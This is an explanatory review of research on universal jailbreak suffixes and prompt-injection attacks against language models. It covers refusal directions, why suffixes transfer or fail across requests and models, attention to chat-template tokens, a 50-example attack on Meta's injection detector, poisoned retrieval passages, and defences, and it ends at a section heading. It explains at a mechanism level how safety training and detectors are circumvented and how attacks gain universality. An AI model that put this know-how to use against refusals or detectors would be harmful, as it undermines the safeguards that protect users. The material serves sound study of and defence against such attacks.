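Text classifiers can have the same weakness as chatbots. Many AI systems use a separate classifier to detect prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker plants in text for the model to read. Ben-Tov and Sharif attacked a popular open detector from Meta that has 86 million parameters. They used 50 prompt injections to find one string that makes the detector label them as harmless. Adding the string to 1,953 unseen injections got the vast majority past the detector.

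This experiment is the closest text equivalent of a universal perturbation on an image classifier, and it has a large test set. But it covers only one string and one detector, so it doesn't show how often a search with 50 examples would succeed.

Someone attacking a text model has an advantage over someone attacking an image classifier. With two labels and a flat boundary, a fixed vector fools at most half of the images, because they start on both sides of the boundary. The prompt injections that a detector catches all start on the same side, as do the harmful requests that a chatbot refuses. A shift in a single direction could in principle move all of them across, so a universal text attack doesn't need a curved boundary to succeed on more than half of its inputs.

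In another experiment, Ben-Tov and Sharif attacked search engines that represent queries and passages as vectors and return the passages closest to the query. They used 61 queries about Harry Potter to write ten malicious passages and added these to a collection of 8 million. For 72 to 76% of 62 held-out queries, at least one malicious passage appeared in the top ten results. They aimed the passages at the average vector of the 61 queries, which is almost exactly the estimation problem of the previous section. All of the queries concerned one topic, so the result shows generalization only within a topic.

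### Why a suffix can fail on another model

The title of the paper by Meade and colleagues refers to transfer across models, not across requests. They repeated searches that Zou and colleagues had run on Vicuna and a related chatbot, Guanaco, and tested the resulting suffixes on other open models. Some suffixes worked on one or two of these models, but the average gain was zero on three models trained with preference optimization. Suffixes made for either the 7-billion-parameter or the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 chatbot didn't transfer to the other.

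Yet the same paper gives evidence that suffixes generalize to unseen requests, even on new topics. The two findings are compatible because requests and models are separate samples. A suffix found with 25 requests on two models still draws on only two examples of models. If part of a weak direction is peculiar to one model, more requests to that model will not average it out, just as more requests from one topic couldn't remove the noise that the whole topic shares.

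Zou and colleagues found almost no overfitting to requests, but a long search could overfit to the models it used. In one search, success on models outside the search rose during the first half and then fell, while the search's own measure of progress levelled off.

A small change to a model can break a suffix. In *Snare* (2026), suffixes found on three open models worked well on those models but never on copies with a small set of additional trained weights. The researchers trained these weights specifically to defeat suffix searches, so ordinary updates may break fewer suffixes.

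Suffixes can still transfer to other models. In 2023, suffixes that Zou and colleagues had found on two Vicuna models worked on about 34% of 388 requests to GPT-3.5 and to GPT-4, but on none to Claude 2. Meade and colleagues also reproduced transfer to GPT-3.5, and they stress that more widely transferable suffixes may exist even though the standard search rarely finds them. *Guiding not Forcing* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) still described transfer as limited. In the same year, Huang and colleagues achieved much higher transfer rates with a search designed to switch off the model's safety training. Their attack worked on 76% of requests to GPT-4o and 48% of requests to o1-preview, which had recently been among OpenAI's leading models.

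### Small open models and frontier systems

All the single-request results with universality scores come from open models with at most 13 billion parameters, released between 2023 and 2025. The researchers could read the weights, compute gradients and run the search for as long as they liked, and no filter screened the suffix before it reached the model.

Someone attacking a current frontier system has much less to work with. In their survey *SoK*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) classify the standard suffix search as needing full access to the model, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't give. Ben-Tov and Sharif compared 14 search methods on four open models and found that one without gradients did about as well as the standard search, so gradients may not be essential. But that method still needed the probabilities that the model assigns to a chosen answer, and a chat window shows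 only the model's reply.

An attacker can get far more guidance from a closed model that isn't a chatbot than from a chatbot that refuses. One of the two search-engine models in the Harry Potter experiment belongs to OpenAI, and Ben-Tov and Sharif attacked it through its public interface. That interface returns the full vector for any text, so the attacker can tell after every query how close the passage is to its target.

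Frontier systems also have other layers of defence. Meade and colleagues drew few conclusions from their tests of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 because they couldn't tell which filters OpenAI was using or whether it had already patched the models against known suffixes. A suffix would have to get past checks like Anthropic's probe and classifier from the first section. The 50-example attack on Meta's detector shows that such a layer can itself be vulnerable to a universal attack, but that detector is small and open, and the attack used its gradients.

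The averages of 2%, 11% and 35% are therefore poor predictions for frontier systems. They fall as the models get larger, but three models from three developers are too few to show that size is the reason. The handwritten template may be a better guide to attacks on closed systems. Most of the jailbreak methods that Xu and colleagues list work by rewriting prompts and require only the ability to send queries. With such methods, the attacker's knowledge of how chatbots behave can replace a search set, and the attacker is more likely to be limited by the number of queries than by the number of different requests.

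## Which internal directions do universal prompts move?

Successful universal suffixes tend to reduce a language model's activations along its refusal direction, a direction that affects whether the model refuses. Unrelated harmful requests activate the same direction, so a suffix found on one request can work on others. This explains only part of the effect. Suffixes also shift activations in other directions, refusal depends on more than one direction, and searches aimed at the refusal direction have had mixed results.

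### Subtracting two averages

The researchers behind *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* found this direction with a method called difference in means. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the activations at the tokens that follow the instruction in the chat format. If a(x) is the activation for instruction x at one layer and one token position, the candidate direction is

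r = (average of a(x) over harmful instructions) − (average of a(x) over harmless instructions)

Each combination of layer and position gives one candidate direction. The researchers used another 32 instructions of each kind to choose the one with the strongest effect on refusal and the weakest effect on everything else.

Harmful and harmless instructions also differ in topic and vocabulary, so the subtraction alone doesn't show that the model uses r to decide whether to refuse. To test this, the researchers first removed each activation's component along r. The models then refused far fewer of 100 new harmful instructions and often gave unsafe answers. Next, the researchers added r to the activations at one layer, and the models began to refuse harmless instructions. For example, one declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

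Both tests worked on 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Removing r barely changed most models' scores on knowledge and mathematics benchmarks, so it doesn't simply break the models.

But refusal depends on more than r. With r removed, Llama-2-7B complied with 80% of the harmful requests in a standard benchmark when it had no system prompt (the standing instructions a developer puts before a conversation), but with only 23% when it had its default one. The system prompt apparently lets the model refuse in a way that doesn't depend on r.

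Estimating r is much like averaging weak directions, except that the noise comes from two averages instead of one. A few dozen examples can give a direction that works on new requests. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) used only 32 prompts of each kind, plus a separate set for choosing the layer and position. Adding the resulting directions made three models refuse nearly everything, and removing the direction for safety refusals eliminated most such refusals.

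### Ten thousand suffixes per model

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* also tested how an adversarial suffix affects the similarity between a model's activations and r. The researchers ran a small Qwen model on 128 harmful instructions unchanged, with the suffix, and with a random string of the same length. They measured the cosine similarity between the last token's activation and r. It was high for the unchanged instructions and stayed high with the random string, but fell to about the level of harmless instructions with the suffix.

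That was one suffix on one model. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, looked for the same effect in thousands of suffixes. They measured three quantities, where a is the activation for the bare request, a′ is the activation for the same request with a suffix, and v is the refusal direction:

- refusal connectivity, a·v: how strongly the bare request activates refusal
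- suffix push, a·v − a′·v: how far the suffix reduces that activation
- orthogonal shift: the length of the part of a′ − a at right angles to v

The researchers used 100 harmful requests from ten risk categories. For Qwen 2.5 (3 billion parameters) and Llama 3.2 (1 billion), they ran 100 searches on each request, producing 10,000 suffixes per model. For Vicuna-13B and Llama-2-7B, they took one published suffix per request. They also tried the suffixes on other requests, and a larger model judged whether each answer was a successful jailbreak. Some suffixes failed on the request they were made for but worked on others.

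Ball and colleagues then used logistic regression to predict which pairs of suffix and request would succeed. The table converts their coefficients into odds. Each number is the factor by which the odds of success change when one quantity rises by one standard deviation, ignoring the other two:

| Quantity | Qwen 2.5 | Vicuna | Llama 2 | Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal connectivity | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
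| Suffix push | 3.4 | 0.95 | 4.6 | 2.5 |
| Orthogonal shift | 2.6 | 1.3 | 7.4 | 2.3 |

Considered separately, suffix push has a large effect on three of the models and almost none on Vicuna, while refusal connectivity seems to matter little. When all three quantities are in the same regression, higher push is associated with more success on every model, including Vicuna, where it roughly triples the odds of success. Higher connectivity cuts those odds to about a quarter on Qwen and Vicuna, and by less on Llama 3.2. Its effect on Llama 2 is not statistically significant.

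The definitions may explain why. A request that strongly activates refusal is harder to jailbreak, but its refusal activation can also be pushed down further. If success depends on the refusal activation that remains after the push, each effect partly obscures the other until the regression separates them.

The combined regression still leaves much unexplained. Its pseudo-R², a measure of fit for which 0 means no better than guessing from the average success rate, was 0.28 on Qwen, 0.21 on Llama 2, 0.13 on Llama 3.2 and 0.07 on Vicuna. The very high statistical significance of many coefficients is also weaker evidence than it appears, because the 800,000 pairs for each small model come from at most 100 requests and are therefore far from independent.

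Orthogonal shift is the hardest of the three to interpret. Its effect could mean that suffixes work partly through directions other than refusal. But the measure combines every direction except refusal into a single length, so it could also just reflect how strongly a suffix disturbs the model. Once the regression includes push, the effect of orthogonal shift nearly disappears on Qwen but remains almost as large as that of push on Llama 2.

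### Similar requests and reworded ones

Ball and colleagues found that similarity in meaning between two requests only weakly predicted whether a suffix made for one would work on the other. They measured similarity with each model's own activations and with a separate model that turns sentences into vectors. On Vicuna, a one-standard-deviation increase in similarity multiplied the odds that suffixes would carry over by 1.4 or 1.5, depending on the measure. On Llama 2, the factor was 0.86 by one measure and 1.2 by the other.

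Similarity still matters somewhat, though. When Ball and colleagues added it to the combined regression, its coefficient on Llama 3.2 was nearly as large as orthogonal shift's (0.42 against 0.49). On Vicuna, adding it raised the pseudo-R² from 0.07 to 0.12.

When the search set is small, it helps if similarity in meaning has little effect on how well suffixes transfer between requests. If requests on the same topic shared much of their noise, suffixes would transfer much better between similar requests than between dissimilar ones. The effects are small, which suggests that requests on the same topic don't share much of their noise, at least among these 100 requests.

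Ball and colleagues also ran two experiments to test whether these quantities cause jailbreaks to succeed. In the first, they had a model reword each request ten times and compared the change in refusal connectivity with the change in success rate. Rewordings that activated refusal more strongly were harder to jailbreak, as expected, but the correlations were only −0.08 on Qwen and −0.18 on Llama 3.2. Connectivity accounts for about 1% of the variation between rewordings on Qwen and 3% on Llama 3.2.

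In the second, they changed the search on Llama 3.2 to favour suffixes with a larger push. Across 20 requests, the share of successful pairs rose from 1.4% to 2.1% at the best of six strengths. Favouring a larger orthogonal shift raised it from 1.5% to 2.7%, but that is a difference of only 53 successes against 29. Picking the best of six strengths exaggerates both gains somewhat. At the highest strengths, both changes made the search worse, so favouring a larger push can backfire when it outweighs finding a compliant answer.

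### Judging harm and refusing are different

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that the refusal direction is distinct from the harmfulness direction, even though a model could refuse because it represents a request as harmful.

Zhao and colleagues compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the formatting that ends the user's turn. They looked at harmful requests that the model had accepted. Activations for these requests were close to those for other harmful requests at the end of the instruction, but close to those for accepted requests at the end of the prompt. The activations therefore seem to reflect mainly harmfulness at the end of the instruction, and mainly the decision to refuse a few tokens later.

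In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, the researchers then asked the model whether a harmless instruction could cause harm, allowing only "Certainly" or "No" as answers. Adding the harmfulness direction to the activations changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction mostly left it at "No". This is good evidence for what the harmfulness direction does, but weaker evidence for what the refusal direction does, because "No" is not a refusal to answer, as a reader of the researchers' online post of the same name pointed out. The researchers replied that the refusal direction may work in a shallow way, by making refusal words more likely. If so, it would favour "No" whether or not the model represents the instruction as harmful.

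Newer work supports the separation but shows that models differ. *HARC* (2026) found that the cosine between the harmfulness and refusal directions changes from layer to layer, and that in Llama 3.1 the directions diverge most in the late layers. It found the same general structure in five model families. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) measured a cosine of only 0.16 between harmfulness and refusal in GPT-OSS, an open OpenAI model. Among the four models it tested, refusal depended on harmfulness in two, though the evidence was causal for only one of them. Refusal depended on broader moral content in the third model, and the result for the fourth was unclear.

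Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks lower the refusal signal while the model still represents the request as harmful. They also report in their post that harmfulness directions can differ between categories of risk, whereas refusal directions are more consistent. This could be why a few examples are enough to find an attack that lowers refusal across many kinds of requests. An attack that made every request look harmless would have to shift a different direction for each kind of harm, so its search set would need examples of each.

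### Cones, types of refusal and types of attack

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, argue that refusal has no single direction. Instead of subtracting averages, they used gradients to search for directions with the same two effects: adding one makes the model refuse harmless requests, and removing it makes the model answer harmful ones. They then looked for whole sets of such directions, of the form

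λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λ at least 0

where the vectors b are at right angles to one another. This set is a cone with N dimensions. In every model they tested from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found cones of up to five dimensions. The quality fell as they added dimensions, because more of the directions they sampled from the cone had little effect. Larger Qwen models held up better in higher dimensions than smaller ones.

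Two directions at right angles can still belong to the same mechanism. Wollschläger and colleagues found that removing one could weaken the model's activation along the other in later layers. They therefore searched for directions that don't affect each other this way and found several, each with a weaker effect than the one before. On a small Gemma 2 model, removing four or more of them together worked better than removing the difference-in-means direction.

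They also searched for suffixes that act on one of these independent directions. The suffixes they found greatly reduced the model's activation along it and jailbroke the model 36% of the time, about as often as removing the direction did. Universal suffixes could therefore work through directions that the difference in means misses. However, Wollschläger and colleagues used the difference-in-means direction to generate the example answers for their direction searches, so the directions they found may be less distinct than they could be.

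Joad and colleagues computed a separate direction for each of 11 types of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, of requests with missing information and of requests beyond the model's abilities. On Gemma 2, the cosine between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were nearly at right angles. Yet adding any one of them made the model refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless, to a similar degree. The main difference was in how the model worded its refusals.

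Removing the direction for safety refusals stopped the models from refusing most harmful requests, but they still refused 30 to 50% of the requests that were incomplete, beyond their abilities or addressed to them as if they were human. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 types of refusal suppressed refusals of every type. Harmful requests, the ones that matter for jailbreaks, therefore have more in common with one another than with other requests that models refuse.

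The strongest evidence against a universal mechanism comes from comparing attack methods. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts that used 35 methods on 300 harmful requests. They trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, to predict whether an attempt would succeed. For methods included in training, the probes' accuracy was at least 70% on all five models and above 80% on three, compared with 50% for guessing. For a method left out of training, average accuracy was typically below 70%, and many probes did worse than guessing.

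Kirch and colleagues also used the probes to change the model's activations. Non-linear probes changed its behaviour more, and more reliably, than linear ones, which suggests that a linear direction misses part of what makes jailbreaks succeed.

But Kirch and colleagues' result concerns different attacks, while a universal attack is a single attack used on different requests. A role-play prompt and a gibberish suffix may exploit different features of a model, even if each exploits the same feature on every request. The result is a concern for anyone who builds a detector from one kind of attack, but it is much weaker evidence about how many requests an attacker needs.

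### How many directions would be too many?

Extra directions that affect refusal make an attacker's task harder only if different requests depend on different directions. In a cone, the attacker can choose among many directions that each work on most requests, so extra dimensions make the task easier. The number of directions therefore doesn't by itself determine how many examples an attack needs.

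Suppose the requests fall into k equally common groups, each with its own direction of length one, and every pair of these directions has cosine c. If an attacker pushes along the average of the k directions, the cosine between the push and each group's direction is

√( (1 + (k − 1)c) / k )

The table compares unrelated directions with directions as similar as those that Joad and colleagues typically found. The last column gives the number of random requests needed for a 95% chance of having at least one from every group:

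| Groups | Cosine with the average if c = 0 | Cosine with the average if c = 0.5 | Requests needed to include every group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.77 | 21 |
| 11 | 0.30 | 0.74 | 57 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.71 | about 750 |

If the directions are unrelated, a few dozen requests are no longer enough once there are around ten groups. As in the earlier example, the push also has to get longer, up to ten times as long for 100 groups.

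If the cosine between directions is 0.5, the length needed is never more than about 1.4 times that for one group, even with thousands of groups. The attacker also doesn't need an example from every group. As with noisy copies of a common vector, the average of ten directions already has a cosine of about 0.95 with the part that all groups share. This would explain why Joad and colleagues could suppress 11 geometrically distinct types of refusal with one mixed direction.

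These figures leave out the noise in individual requests, which Joad and colleagues reduced by averaging 32 prompts for each direction. They also depend on the assumption that every pair of directions is equally similar, which is not true of the 11 types. Even so, the measured directions are much closer to the favourable case than to the unfavourable one.

Some evidence suggests that the most effective direction varies by request. Wollschläger and colleagues sampled several directions from a four-dimensional cone and chose the most effective one for each request. This worked better than removing a single direction and randomly sampling the same small number of answers. The gain stopped growing at about four dimensions, so for this small model, a few dozen requests still seem enough to cover the useful directions.

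### Attacks aimed at the refusal direction

If universal suffixes work by moving the refusal direction, a search that targets this direction should find suffixes that work on more requests. Huang and colleagues found that, on 50 held-out requests to GPT-4o, targeting this direction raised the best suffix's success rate from 2% to 22% with one search method and from 56% to 76% with another.

Huang and colleagues also changed the search's target answer, which could account for part of the gain. Ben-Tov and Sharif tested the two changes separately in a controlled comparison on Gemma 3. Targeting the refusal direction gave no consistent gain in universality, unlike changing the target answer, as described in the previous section.

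*Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (Cakar, Guan and Kehe, 2026) gives Huang and colleagues less support than it first appears to. On Llama-2-7B, its best suffix aimed at the refusal direction avoided common refusal phrases on 91% of held-out requests, compared with 76% for a standard suffix and 39% for no suffix. But two classifiers judged only 9% and 1% of the resulting answers harmful. The suffix mostly changed how the model declined or evaded requests, not whether it complied. The comparison also used only one suffix per method, each from a short search.

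When Cakar and colleagues directly removed the direction, the same classifiers judged 54% and 62% of the answers harmful. The direction clearly affects refusal in this model, even though adding words to a prompt may not easily change the activations along it. The suffix probably failed because it didn't move the activations far enough, or moved them in the wrong places.

The other results may differ because they come from different models. Huang and colleagues worked on Llama 3, and Ball and colleagues saw a small gain on Llama 3.2. The standard search rarely succeeds on either model. On a model that is easier to attack, the standard search may already find suffixes that suppress refusal, as it did on the small Qwen model, and targeting the refusal direction would then add little. Nobody has tested this explanation on enough models to confirm it. The evidence that the refusal direction controls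 refusal is much stronger than the evidence that targeting it makes a suffix more universal.

### The same direction in another model

All 13 models in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* had a refusal direction, but the researchers had to compute it separately for each model because the first number in one model's activations has no particular relation to the first number in another's. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) show how this affects attacks.

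Suppose a network outputs w·φ(x), where φ(x) is the list of H activations for input x and w is a fixed vector. A second network rotates both the activations and w in the same way, so it gives the same output as the first for every input. Any change to the input therefore has the same effect on both outputs. But adding a vector δ to the activations changes the first network's output by w·δ and the second's by w·Qδ, where the matrix Q describes the rotation.

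If the rotation is random, the attack is equally likely to push the second network's output the right way or the wrong way. For the δ of a given length that works best on the first network, the effect on the second network, as a fraction of the effect on the first, averages zero with a standard deviation of 1/√H, where H is the number of values in the activations. For H = 4,096, the standard deviation is about 1.6%.

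Gupta and colleagues saw the same pattern in real models. They trained ten image networks that differed only in their random starting weights, and computed universal perturbations from just 20 images of one class. Pixel perturbations worked about as well, or slightly less well, on the other networks. Activation perturbations mostly failed to transfer, though those at the first layer transferred slightly.

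For language models, a single short sequence of optimized vectors, entered in place of tokens, worked on many requests to the model it was made for. It rarely worked on other models, even those with activations of the same length, unless the models' activations were already closely aligned. In a separate test, ordinary text suffixes found with 25 requests on two vision-language models had success rates of 0 to 100% on 14 others. Text changes can therefore transfer between models, but they don't always, because real models don't compute exactly the same function.

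This also explains a difference between images and text. Researchers can compare the weak directions of two image classifiers because both take the same pixels as input, and some of those directions are shared. Two chatbots may both have a refusal direction, but an attacker can't copy it from one to the other. They can, however, respond similarly to the same words. Ball and colleagues found that suffixes from Llama 3.2 worked better on Qwen than suffixes from Qwen did on Llama 3.2. The Llama 3.2 suffixes that pushed further against refusal were more likely to succeed on Qwen.

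## How can one short suffix have the same effect on every request?

A suffix can affect different requests in the same way because it acts mainly on a few tokens that every prompt shares. Chat software puts these template tokens after the user's message to mark where the answer begins, and whether the model refuses depends heavily on its activations there. A strong suffix supplies most of the information that attention brings to these tokens, so the request has little influence on them. This makes a suffix found by searching on one request less likely to overfit to that request. The evidence that suffixes work through the template tokens is strong for small models, but there is only moderate evidence that this makes some suffixes universal.

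### Blocking and copying the signal

The request comes first, then the suffix, then the template tokens, then the answer. Attention carries information only forwards, so the suffix can't change the request's activations. It can affect the answer either through the template tokens or directly, when the model attends to the suffix while writing.

Ben-Tov and colleagues took 1,000 successful attacks on Gemma 2 and blocked attention from the suffix to one later group of tokens at a time, in every layer. Blocking the route to the template tokens made nearly all the attacks fail, but blocking the direct route to the opening words of the answer only occasionally did.

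The suffix must do more than make the model start its answer with agreeable words. When the researchers forced the answer to start with spaces, punctuation or an agreeable word, blocking the template route still stopped nearly every attack. When they supplied a whole agreeable opening, blocking had less effect, but for most suffixes it still made over 60% of the attacks fail.

The blocking test shows that the attack depends on this route. To test whether the route is enough, Ben-Tov and colleagues used 300 pairs of attacks, each with one failed and one successful attack on the same request. They copied the attention outputs at the template tokens from the successful attack into the failed one. This made most of the failed attacks succeed. Also copying the outputs at the first few answer tokens worked slightly better.

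Because both attacks in a pair contained the same request, the copied outputs could include something specific to it. A stricter test would copy them from a successful attack on one request into a failed attack on another. Leong, Yin and colleagues ran a similar test without a suffix in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?* (2025). While a model was answering a harmful request, they replaced part of the information it reads from the template tokens with the corresponding information from a harmless request. The models then complied about as often as under specialized jailbreaks, or more often.

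The harmless request can't have supplied the content of a harmful answer, so that content must have come from the harmful request itself. The template tokens affected whether the model answered at all. If these two effects are largely separate, a suffix only has to change whether the model answers, and the content can still come from each request.

### Where refusal is decided

Leong and colleagues also compared the influence of the template tokens and the request's own tokens in six models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They replaced information from a harmful request with information from a harmless one, either at the template tokens or at the request's tokens, and measured how far the model's final activations moved towards compliance. Changing a few attention heads at the template tokens had a large effect, while changing many heads at the request's tokens had much less effect on most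 models.

*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) likewise found that template tokens carry a much clearer safety signal than the tokens of the answer. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the refusal signal depends mostly on the request's tokens in early layers. In middle layers, it depends more on the template tokens, although punctuation in the request can still carry some of it.

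The template's wording is the same in every prompt, so its tokens can reflect harm only if attention has carried that information over from the request. Leong and colleagues tracked this harm signal in Llama 3 during several kinds of attack, including suffixes and handwritten prompts. Successful attacks reduced it at every template token. In failed attacks, the signal at the last few template tokens started low but rose sharply in the middle layers, to about its level for an ordinary harmful request. To succeed, an attack apparently has to keep the signal low through those layers.

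### Measuring a suffix's dominance

Ben-Tov and colleagues measure how much of this information comes from the suffix with a dominance score. Let y be the vector that attention adds to the last template token's activation at one layer. It is a sum of contributions from the tokens up to that point. If y_S is the part that comes from the suffix, the suffix's dominance is

D_S = (y_S · y) / ‖y‖²

The suffix's score is the length of its contribution in the direction of the total, divided by the total's length. In two dimensions, if the suffix contributes (4, 1) and the request contributes (1, −1), the total is (5, 0) and their scores are 0.8 and 0.2. The scores of all the tokens add up to 1, though a group's score can be negative or above 1 if contributions cancel. Unlike an attention weight, the score also depends on the information the model takes from each token.

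The researchers compared suffixes found by automated search with five other kinds of added text on 30 harmful requests: random text, irrelevant facts, instructions about style, forceful instructions to begin with something harmless, and handwritten jailbreak instructions. Averaged over the upper half of the layers, the suffixes found by search contributed more than 1.5 times as much as any other kind of text, including the forceful instructions.

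The request's contribution shrank at the same time. In one example on Gemma 2, it began to shrink after about the seventh layer, and the suffix dominated from about the fifteenth.

### Dominance and universality

Ben-Tov and colleagues scored 350 suffixes on Gemma 2 to test whether more dominant suffixes are also more universal. A suffix's average dominance at layer 20 had a Spearman correlation of 0.55 with its universality score (95% interval 0.47 to 0.62). Spearman correlation compares two rankings, and 1 means they are identical. If both quantities are roughly normally distributed after rescaling, 0.55 means the more dominant of two randomly chosen suffixes is also the more universal about 69% of the time.

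The true interval is probably somewhat wider, because some of the suffixes came from different stages of the same search. The researchers also picked the layer with the highest correlation, and there was no correlation in the first and last layers. But they found a similar correlation of 0.62 on Qwen 2.5, with 100 suffixes and an interval of 0.46 to 0.74.

The trend remained when the researchers measured dominance on a single randomly chosen request, so dominance seems to depend largely on the suffix, not the request. It also remained when they used only attempts that the model had refused, which means dominance is not just a side effect of the model starting to comply.

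The most universal suffixes consistently had very high dominance, but dominance varied widely among failed attacks. High dominance therefore seems necessary but not sufficient for a suffix to be highly universal. One likely reason it isn't sufficient is that the score measures how much a suffix contributes, not whether it pushes towards or away from refusal.

Direction does seem to matter. Ben-Tov and colleagues also measured the suffix's contribution along a direction that separates successful attacks from failed ones, and this too correlated with universality. *From Stories to Features* (2026) compared activations at the last template token before and after adding a suffix. Across models, suffixes consistently shifted safety-related features, including those for generating harmful content and disclosing secrets. This agrees with the previous section's evidence on the refusal direction.

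The modified search described earlier is better evidence that dominance causes universality than the correlation, which can't establish cause. The search favoured this attention route and produced more universal suffixes from one request on all three models tested.

### What is left to overfit

Reducing the request's influence could have the same effect as averaging over more requests, because both reduce the noise specific to each request. If a suffix cut that noise to a third of its size, the variance would fall to a ninth, and one request would be as informative as nine would be otherwise.

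This would explain how a search on a single request can find a suffix that generalizes, even when generalization isn't part of the search's objective. The request makes the model more likely to refuse, so the search favors suffixes that reduce the request's influence. A suffix that does this for one request probably does it for others, since the template tokens and the attention heads that read from them stay the same.

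However, a low dominance score for the request doesn't prove that the template tokens contain little information about it. Suffix tokens come after the request, so they can attend to it and pass information about it to the template tokens. That information would count toward the suffix's dominance score. Preventing the suffix tokens from attending to the request would help settle this, but nobody seems to have reported such a test.

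The request also has more influence early in the search. Ben-Tov and colleagues found that the suffix's dominance grows as the search proceeds, so the first token choices may still depend heavily on the one request in the search set. That could be one reason single-request suffixes differ so much in universality.

### Other attacks, and text placed before the request

Ben-Tov and colleagues studied one family of attacks, mostly on a model with 2 billion parameters. In *Attention Slipping*, Hu, Chen and Ho (2025) studied four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They measured the attention from the prompt's last token to the harmful request, as a fraction of its value when the request appears alone. On Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, the median fraction fell from about 0.8 at the start of a suffix search to about 0.3 at the end.

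The suffix's length can't explain the fall in attention to the request. Any added text takes some attention away from the request, because attention weights add up to 1, but the suffix stayed the same length throughout the search.

Hu and colleagues saw the same pattern with two kinds of attack that don't use gibberish suffixes, one that refines a readable prompt and one that fills the prompt with example conversations. They replaced varying shares of the attack text with a placeholder. The more of the original text they kept, the more often the attack succeeded and the less attention the request received. These measurements don't show that the reduced attention causes the attacks to succeed. They also cover only attention weights, not the information that attention carries from each token.

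*Beyond Suffixes* (Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan, 2026) provides the main contrary evidence. It tested five models with about 7 billion parameters each, placing the searched text either after the request or before it. Suffixes drew more attention in the later layers, as in the earlier work. With prefixes, the model's attention stayed mostly on the request in most layers, even when the attack succeeded. Prefixes succeeded about as often as suffixes (52% against 56% on average across the five models).

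An attack can therefore succeed without drawing attention away from the request. The order of the tokens may explain this, because text placed before the request can change the request's own activations, which a suffix can't do. The text could then influence the template tokens through the request. Eddoubi and colleagues found more attention to this text in earlier layers, which is consistent with that explanation. They also measured attention from the answer's tokens instead of the template tokens, and they didn't test how well each string worked on other requests. Their result limits what we can infer from attention weights, but it doesn't contradict the blocking and copying tests, which nobody seems to have repeated on a frontier model.

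### The image as background noise

Image attacks show a similar imbalance. A network's scores for a perturbed photograph follow the universal perturbation more than the photograph. In *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) found that, on VGG-19, the imbalance was greater for a perturbation designed to make the network choose one particular label than for one designed to cause any mistake. When a perturbation was made for a single image, the network's scores stayed closer to those for the original photograph, even though the label changed.

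If the photograph acts like noise, it shouldn't matter much which photographs the attacker uses in the search. Zhang and colleagues tested this with ImageNet and three unrelated collections of photographs. On GoogLeNet, the perturbations found with each of the four collections produced the chosen label on 59 to 60% of ImageNet test images. Perturbations found with plain white images or random noise did worse, so the choice of background still matters somewhat.

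This resembles the text result, in which a universal attack largely determines the model's response and the input it is added to has little influence. The parallel is loose, because Zhang and colleagues compared final outputs, while Ben-Tov and colleagues measured contributions inside the model. *Attention Hijacking* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) links the two kinds of input. In models that answer questions about images, an altered image kept its effect on new questions only when attention stayed on the image.

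### Safety training and the first few words

Safety training may make it easier for one suffix to work on many requests, because it makes refusals begin in nearly the same way. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda et al., 2024) reports that 96% of Llama-2-7B-Chat's answers to 330 harmful instructions began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The paper also compares safety-trained versions of Llama 2 and Gemma with the original models. Their next-token predictions differed far more over the first few tokens of a harmful answer than later on.

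The opening of an answer has a large effect on the rest. Without safety training, Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 69% of the instructions. When the researchers started its answers with a refusal phrase, the rate fell to between 2% and 16%, depending on the phrase. When they started a safety-trained model's answers with increasingly long portions of harmful answers, its rate of harmful answers rose quickly from near zero to over 50%.

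*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) proposes an explanation for this effect of training. Once an answer begins with a refusal, the model tends to keep refusing. Training then has little to correct in the later tokens, so most of the learning happens at the start of the answer.

Refusals of unrelated requests therefore depend on much the same short opening, and the template tokens come immediately before it. A suffix that prevents this opening for one request is likely to prevent it for others. This can't be the whole explanation, because blocking the template route stopped many attacks even when the researchers had already supplied an agreeable opening. But Qi and colleagues found that training a model to refuse even after a harmful opening made it more resistant to suffix attacks, which suggests shallow training is part of the cause.

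Newer training methods can affect later parts of the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trained three models in stages and measured how strongly training suppressed the tokens of unsafe answers. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, the suppression was 2.7 times as strong as with standard preference training. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which trains models that reason before answering, reports a change that lasts through both the reasoning and the final answer. A suffix's effect on the template tokens might not be enough to make such a model comply, because the model could still detect the harm while reasoning and refuse.

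## What does a shared weakness mean for how much a defence covers?

A defender who can remove a shared weakness can stop many attacks, including unseen ones, but the shared weakness doesn't help a defender who patches known attacks one at a time. Retraining an image network on ten universal perturbations left it vulnerable to most new ones. Defences that act on a direction or an attention route inside a language model have stopped many attacks that weren't used to build them, though rarely all. Few researchers have tested such defences against attackers who know about them and search for new attacks.

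### Two opposite predictions

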